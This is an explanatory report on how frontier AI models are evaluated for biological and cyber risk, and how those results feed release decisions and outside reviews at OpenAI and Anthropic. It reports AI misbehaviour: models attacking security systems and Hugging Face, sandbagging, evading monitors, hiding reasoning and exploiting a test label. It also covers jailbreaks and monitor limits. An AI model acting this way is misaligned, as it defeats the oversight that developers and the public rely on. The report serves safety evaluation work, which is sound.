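The trial may also have overstated or understated the danger outside the laboratory. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials, which Active Site provided, and complete the work from start to finish instead of as separate and sometimes simplified tasks. But an attacker might have years to practise, better models or more skill at using them. About 40% of the participants with AI models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. However, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

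METR (2026), one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters about the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's answers, so the trial may explain only part of the change. The respondents also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase in risk fits the earlier point about bottlenecks, since a would-be attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

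### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still used Hong's trial as its randomised laboratory evidence. In November, Reflection AI reported a small written exercise that compared Beam with Kimi K3 and found no statistically significant difference. The company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

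A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like Active Site's. Four people worked on that trial for more than a year, and developers launched four frontier models while it was running. METR therefore suggests running a trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. One trial could test several models, because most of the cost is the same however many models the participants use.

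The suggestion works only if developers can strengthen their safeguards after a trial with worrying results. A company can do that with a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model such as Beam once people have downloaded it. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to finish a trial before release.

Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. METR considers a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise a trial, a bigger obstacle than money. More money is also available through the AI Biosecurity Lab set up by the UK government, which has £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

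Trials with experts would be even harder to run than trials with beginners, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and it is harder to judge a team's progress on something new than to check whether a beginner has followed an established procedure. Expert trials matter because some of the most worrying biology projects that Anthropic's investigators found involved trained scientists.

### Capture the flag and cyber ranges

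Cyber specialists can test a model's hacking ability without recruiting people to use the model. The simplest exercises are capture-the-flag tasks. A security researcher hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or computer with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to find the flag. A scorer only has to check whether the model submitted the right text.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two limitations of these tasks. The researcher tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker has to decide what is worth pursuing. Solutions to many public tasks are also online, so a model may already know them. Specialists can avoid the second problem by writing private tasks or using real software. For example, Anthropic included a version of the Firefox browser in its cyber tests for Claude Mythos 5.1.

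Cyber ranges are more demanding because the model has to explore a simulated network of many machines, move from one to another, gain wider access and adapt when something doesn't work. Combining these steps is harder than doing each one alone, because a model can lose track of a password it found an hour earlier or spend its whole budget on a dead end.

One of UK AISI's cyber ranges takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. The improvement may well be real, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to be sure. If both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

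For a threat modeller, the April result already showed that the model could complete a long attack on a network like this one. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, it would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10. In practice a model can often retry a step, so it can reach these rates with a lower chance of success on each try.

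Cyber ranges usually have no active defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so nobody notices strange activity, disconnects a machine or changes the passwords. Such a range doesn't test whether the model can stay hidden, or recover when a defender takes away its access. The people who build a range also make sure there is a way through it, and a real network may not have one.

Even a small amount of defence could make a 32-step attack much less likely to succeed. If a defender has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, only 19% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would get through (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 12%. If the chance at each step were only 1%, 72% of those attacks would still succeed. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, so success on an undefended range is a better guide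 to their risk than to a bank's.

Anthropic's contests between AI attackers and AI defenders are one way to fill this gap. Specialists could also put human defenders on the range, but then each attempt would take up the defenders' time, and the result would depend on their skill.

### How the two fields differ

| | Biology | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.9 million for Hong's trial | Specialists' time to build a range, then computing for each run |
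| Speed | More than a year for a large trial | Months to build a range, but much less time to test another model |
| Realism | Real laboratory work on harmless substitutes | Real software and realistic networks, usually without defenders |
| Secrecy | Nobody can patch a dangerous method | Developers can often fix a flaw before evaluators publish it |
| Classified knowledge | Useful for judging weapons programmes | Useful for judging what states can already do |

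Cyber specialists have the easier job in most respects. Their tests can closely resemble real attacks because both take place on computers, and they can rerun the tests whenever a new model appears. The results are also clearer, since a model either breaks into the machine or doesn't. Biologists have to infer the danger from question sets, expert opinion and an occasional trial, so a null result in biology leaves more room for doubt than one from a well-built cyber range. However, new models can quickly outgrow a cyber test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with UK AISI's.

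Specialists in both fields must report their findings without helping anyone misuse them. Biologists rely on harmless substitutes and careful editing. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Anthropic expects its biologists to keep their threat datasets secure, and its cyber specialists to be discreet about sensitive projects.

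Findings in biology may have to stay secret for much longer than findings in cyber security. CAISI reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them by the next business day, and both could then discuss the work in public. A dangerous biological method may remain dangerous for decades. Outside readers are therefore likely to learn less about the most worrying results in biology and to have to place more trust in the people who saw them.

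Governments can help where the relevant knowledge is classified. CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical, biological and other abilities that matter to national security, and it red-teamed Claude Opus 4.5 for Anthropic. Government specialists may know which obstacles have stopped real weapons programmes, and which hacking techniques hostile states already have. A developer without this knowledge could mistake an old technique for a new one, or fail to notice that an ordinary-looking answer solves a difficult problem.

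Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case because so much of the knowledge is secret. A company's own physicist may be unable to tell whether a worrying answer is correct, and a government specialist who can tell may not be free to explain why. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, to test its models and develop a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. A company can act on such an agency's verdict, but its engineers may be unable to check the reasoning.

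## From test results to a release decision

Evaluators' findings reach a company's leaders in a written argument about how dangerous a model could be and whether its protections are good enough. Evaluators help write that argument but don't decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive makes it jointly with one other member of staff.

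### Who recommends and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every frontier model before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower work such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming.

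If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without hearing from the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

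Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its third major version, relies on risk reports that each cover all the company's public models. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

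The two companies' thresholds overlap but are not interchangeable. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's shorthand for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons.

| Harm | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a weapon with no human involvement | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon. CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new one |
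| Cyber attacks | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant in 2024 | Fully automates research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
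| Harmful action by the model itself | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

The same result can therefore have different consequences at the two companies. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, but its policy has no cyber threshold. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

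Anthropic's release decisions also depend less automatically on test results than they once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

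Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses its AI research threshold if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can expect the company to publish an analysis and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, but can't count on a pause. Under OpenAI's framework, if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly and remains the more protective of the two.

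### The Head of Preparedness

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run its side of this process. The person hired would lead a small research team and be directly responsible for capability evaluations, threat models and safeguard design. They would also revise the framework as risks changed, guide colleagues' interpretation of results and make sure those results "directly inform launch decisions". The advert mentioned no power to stop a launch, so the post's authority lay in controlling the evidence the decision-makers would see.

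OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), he held the post for about five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this to TNW and said that the research leaders for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams are responsible for the separate risks.

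That arrangement puts specialists closer to the engineers who build the models, which may help them notice problems sooner. However, the risks are connected. A model with strong hacking skills might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to detect misuse in biology, for example, so someone has to be responsible for considering both risks together.

### Ruling a capability out

Assessors usually conclude that a model can't do something because it failed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four biology tests for Critical ability. Each measures a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but none involves making a weapon.

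| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still package its DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear next as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

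The reasoning is that these tasks are narrower than designing a new pathogen, so a model that struggles with them probably can't do the harder job either. This is sensible as long as the harder job requires these skills. But an attacker might find another route, or use specialised biology software to make up for the model's weakness.

The thresholds are also partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI set three of them with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. Lowering the first test's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would have put both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol over it, while moderately lower thresholds for the second and third tests wouldn't have changed the results.

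Low scores can have causes unrelated to biology. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to choose which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The indicative threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI didn't tell the models that exactly one candidate was correct each time. Choosing one at random should have been right about 20% of the time, so Astra's score suggests that it misjudged how many proteins to choose or had some other difficulty with the format. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one candidate was correct from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

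Results from outside OpenAI were less reassuring. SecureBio reported that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power. One version also gave the first answer to receive full marks on SecureBio's test of evading DNA-order screening, though SecureBio's reviewers questioned how well the method would work in practice.

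Astra may also have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could do this without detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This isn't evidence that Astra did so in the biology tests, where nobody asked it to, but finding no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence that the model did its best than it was for earlier models. Under OpenAI's framework, assessors must either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored. They would struggle to choose that limit if they couldn't tell when the model was holding back.

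### Treating a threshold as reached

Assessors can also reverse the burden of proof and apply the stronger protections unless they can rule the ability out. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The argument for this precaution is that wrongly skipping it could do far more harm than wrongly taking it. If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, the precaution is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than ten times its cost. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so even a fairly small probability can justify expensive safeguards. The disadvantage is that the company may stop trying to find out what the model can do. Once it has treated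 several models as High, that rating no longer distinguishes between them, and the evaluators need tests for the next threshold.

GPT-6 Astra went through both stages in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately tightened access to the model, monitored its use for risky actions and paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

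By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as its headline result a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This score was weaker evidence than it looked, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

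The strongest evidence came from specialists who tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

Evidence like this is more conclusive than failed tests, because a working attack can't be a scoring fluke. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge how far the skill would extend to others. It was probably right to be cautious, since most software can be searched for flaws in the same way.

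Under the framework, the Critical rating should have halted further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, with the Astra assessment under way, it was still describing an update as future work.

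OpenAI slowed down by delaying parts of Astra's development and holding its largest planned training run until 28 August. But some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and the company announced the Critical rating in the same post that declared the safeguards adequate. It released the model two days later. *Path to Astra* explains what the safeguards have to prevent, but doesn't give a measurable standard for how reliably they have to prevent it. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met a demanding requirement or decided that the safeguards it had built were enough.

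### How much rests on judgement at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold because it couldn't confidently rule this out, but it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2. Applying the definition of CB-2 requires judgement, because assessors have to decide whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

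Anthropic also argues by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. It noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. Any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would therefore carry over to Opus 5. Soon afterwards, Anthropic became less certain about this kind of risk when it learned how its models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

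For automated AI research, part of the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold improvement in a normal year, or ninefold in total. A year at double the pace would multiply that by nine again, giving an 81-fold improvement rather than an 18-fold one. A model could double every researcher's productivity and still fall well short of that pace, because computing power and the time that experiments take also limit progress.

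The assessors compare the company's pace of progress with the fastest that the field has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. They then decide whether automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly caused a substantial part of any increase. A benchmark can help with the comparison, but to judge the cause, the assessors need to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without its own models. The researchers who use those models every day are best placed to make that estimate.

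### From "it can't" to "the safeguards would stop it"

For several years developers mostly argued that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained why researchers expected this argument to fail. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that experts scored with internet access. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that the argument would fail within a year. He was roughly right about biology, since OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary rating in July 2025.

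A developer whose model can do something dangerous has to show that attackers won't be able to use the ability and that the model won't use it on its own. OpenAI's framework lists claims a developer might make to support this, and each gives evaluators something different to test.

| Claim | What an evaluator could test |
|---|---|
| Attackers can't get the model to help them | How much time and money a red team needs to get harmful assistance |
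| Monitoring would catch attackers in time | What share of simulated misuse the monitors detect, and how quickly staff respond |
| Only trustworthy people have access | Whether someone with a banned account can open another |
| The model won't choose to cause harm | What it does when it has an opportunity to break the rules |
| The system would stop the model if it tried | Whether a red team playing the part of a hostile model can get past the monitors and barriers |

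Evaluators still have to measure capability, because it determines how strong the protections need to be. But more of the job now resembles security testing, and the results depend on how hard the tester tries to break those protections.

Astra's safeguards show why evaluators need to test protections in combination. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one of ten past Astra. OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring for this reason. A classifier that caught 90% of the requests that got past the model would reduce the attacker's chance over ten attempts to about 8%. This assumes that a request that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier, which testers can check only by attacking both at once.

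A developer can now hold back a model because of how it behaves, regardless of its abilities. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them internally. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that an absence of failures doesn't establish that the model will be reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise evaluations.

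OpenAI's second line of defence is to monitor the model's actions and written reasoning, but this has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The argument from safeguards therefore still depends on the model being unable to get past its monitors, which evaluators will find harder to establish as models improve.

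Even a monitor that works needs people to act on its alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem during internal training or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An evaluator could reasonably ask how much damage a model like Astra could do in that hour.

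### Judging an employer's product

Most of the people who write and review these assessments work for the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, the leaders who make the final decision also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can choose to renew them. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that the company didn't name the members when it published the framework in April 2025. The advert for Head of Preparedness asked for someone who could deliver high-quality work "on tight timelines".

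Developers have commercial reasons to release models quickly. TNW reports that OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work ahead of an expected stock market listing, while chief executive Sam Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests". OpenAI had previously dissolved two other safety teams, including one led by Jan Leike, who left in 2024. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of building "shiny products".

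This is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't establish that the pressure changed a rating. In Astra's case, OpenAI chose the rating that meant delays to its research and extra computing costs. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

That cost may help explain an earlier mistake. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every training run or evaluation in which a model used tools. Tests after the attack led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, the company already had safeguards that worked but hadn't applied them where they were needed. Outside assessors might have made the same mistake, but they would have had less reason to worry about the computing bill.

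Both companies offer staff some protection if they disagree. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, they can take it to a member of the board. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees can also read each risk report without redactions, and could object if the public version were misleading.

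These measures are most useful when someone has broken a rule. They are much less help to an evaluator who thinks colleagues set a threshold too high or gave too much weight to a reassuring test, because the frameworks leave those decisions to judgement. Anthropic's annual outside review of compliance has the same limitation, since it checks whether the company followed procedure, not whether its conclusions were right. Evaluators can protect themselves to some extent by recording, before they see any scores, which results would change their minds. If the company later moves the threshold, its leaders will have to explain why.

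## Independent evaluation before release

Developers also invite outside organisations to test a model, or to check the company's own assessment, before its public release. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons: outsiders can confirm a company's results, reach a conclusion by a different method, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Outside evaluators don't answer to the leaders who want to release the model. But they can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and the developer largely sets the terms.

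### An engagement from start to finish

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what the work should cover. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of engagement. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular ability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and score how much it would help an expert like themselves or a novice. In a methodology review, outsiders examine tests the company has already run.

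OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, because few outside organisations could have repeated the tests. Its staff had trained the models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to find out what an attacker could do with them after release. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

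The developer and the evaluator also need to agree on what claim the test should support. In its May 2026 advice to evaluators, OpenAI distinguished between finding the most a model can do, testing its safeguards and comparing it with other models. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak and used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak working throughout long tasks. A test with simple one-off prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about how well the safeguards resist attack.

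OpenAI's assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company has published extracts from some of them. Assessors can use their work in non-commercial research and publications if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. The confidential material includes unreleased models, their outputs, anything the assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the agreement itself. In one extract, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

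Evaluators have more freedom to publish after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on the public model. If OpenAI had blocked a finding before release, the evaluator could therefore try to reproduce it. But the model would already be in use, and the evaluator might no longer have access to the special versions of the model that made the finding possible.

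The special model versions that developers give evaluators are often the most valuable part of their agreement. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer plans to release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Testing both lets evaluators see what ordinary users will get and what an attacker could get by defeating the protections. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both kinds of version, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex as a harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

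Evaluators need answers from the developer because outsiders can't see some facts that could invalidate a result. For example, an evaluator who reads a model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging needs to know whether the developer has trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. METR first used an "assurance checklist" to get such answers with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

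Evaluators have to keep developers' information secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codenames. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, listed in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

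Time is usually the tightest constraint. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but got only four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

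Arrangements for outside testing vary between developers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator of o3 was more than two weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks, but wouldn't name its evaluators. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities for the model the survey asked about.

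A short deadline can make a model look safer than it is. METR's time-horizon evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, so an evaluator with four days has to drop tests, run them fewer times or spend less effort on elicitation. The developer also has less time to respond, and if the evaluator finds a serious problem two days before a planned release, the developer has to postpone it or rush a fix.

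During the tests, OpenAI shares advice on how to get the best performance from its models and asks capability evaluators to include at least a baseline run with Codex. This protects against weak elicitation, but an evaluator who used only the developer's setup would lose much of the benefit of being an outsider. Evaluators also have to protect their tests from the developer. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks private and regularly checks whether models do worse on it than on the tasks it shares, which would suggest that the shared tasks had leaked into training. It gives companies summary scores so that they can't see which questions a model got wrong and train it to answer them.

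Finally, the evaluator drafts a report and the developer reviews it. OpenAI checks drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. The findings usually appear as a summary in the system card, and OpenAI makes the final decision about what it includes. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. SecureBio does so when disclosure is safe, partly to stop companies from presenting its findings out of context.

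### Company approval and formal oversight

METR says at the start of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

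METR says OpenAI didn't soften this report, but METR gave the warning because the company could have stopped it from publishing a damning one. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, which gave OpenAI little reason to object. Readers can't infer from this how OpenAI would have responded if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

Readers might also never learn that a report was blocked, because both the findings and the contract are confidential. Published evaluations are therefore only those that developers have approved. A formal overseer, such as an aviation regulator, can demand evidence and act on it without the manufacturer's consent. METR could not, because it depended on OpenAI's invitation and OpenAI was free to ignore its advice.

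METR supports the informal arrangement for now because it lets both sides work out what to test and how, without the friction of a regulatory relationship. This is reasonable while the methods are immature. But because the arrangement is informal, a company shouldn't cite such an evaluation as proof that someone is holding it to account.

METR also believes that distinguishing a safer model from one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide that access, and no change to the contract would remove this limit.

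### Reviewing a developer's argument

An outside reviewer can also examine whether the evidence supports the company's written case that a risk is low. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Its reviews have become more critical, and the most recent one that drew wide attention relied on evidence the public can't see.

The first, a rehearsal, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* from October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning when working on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

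For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and samples of its test data. They interviewed key Anthropic employees and sent the company an assurance checklist. They also asked how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

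METR agreed that the risk was low and fully accepted the first claim, but it had doubts about the other two. Anthropic's argument relied on the idea that a model with harmful intentions would reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could have harmful tendencies that were more like instincts, and act on them without writing anything suspicious. It considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

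The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues by then, though some of the issues in the published version are new.

METR also examined Anthropic's redactions, asking what kinds of information the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR thought they were justified. However, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment that they were satisfactory.

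In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further.

METR (2026) was much more critical in its May review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research in any field. Some of its evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and it was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

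METR also identified a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which had concentrated on full automation of AI research. A model could greatly speed up that research, and so contribute to the danger, long before it could do all the work.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests after the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. Someone who read only the verdict would miss the more important finding that Anthropic's argument had failed. A company may use the same argument for its next model, when the conclusion may no longer be true.

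In the autumn METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, those on misalignment and automated research. Anthropic had written that its models hadn't reached its threshold for AI research, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company invited METR to investigate that claim and gave it 11 weeks of access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data about training, and interviewed the people who build the models.

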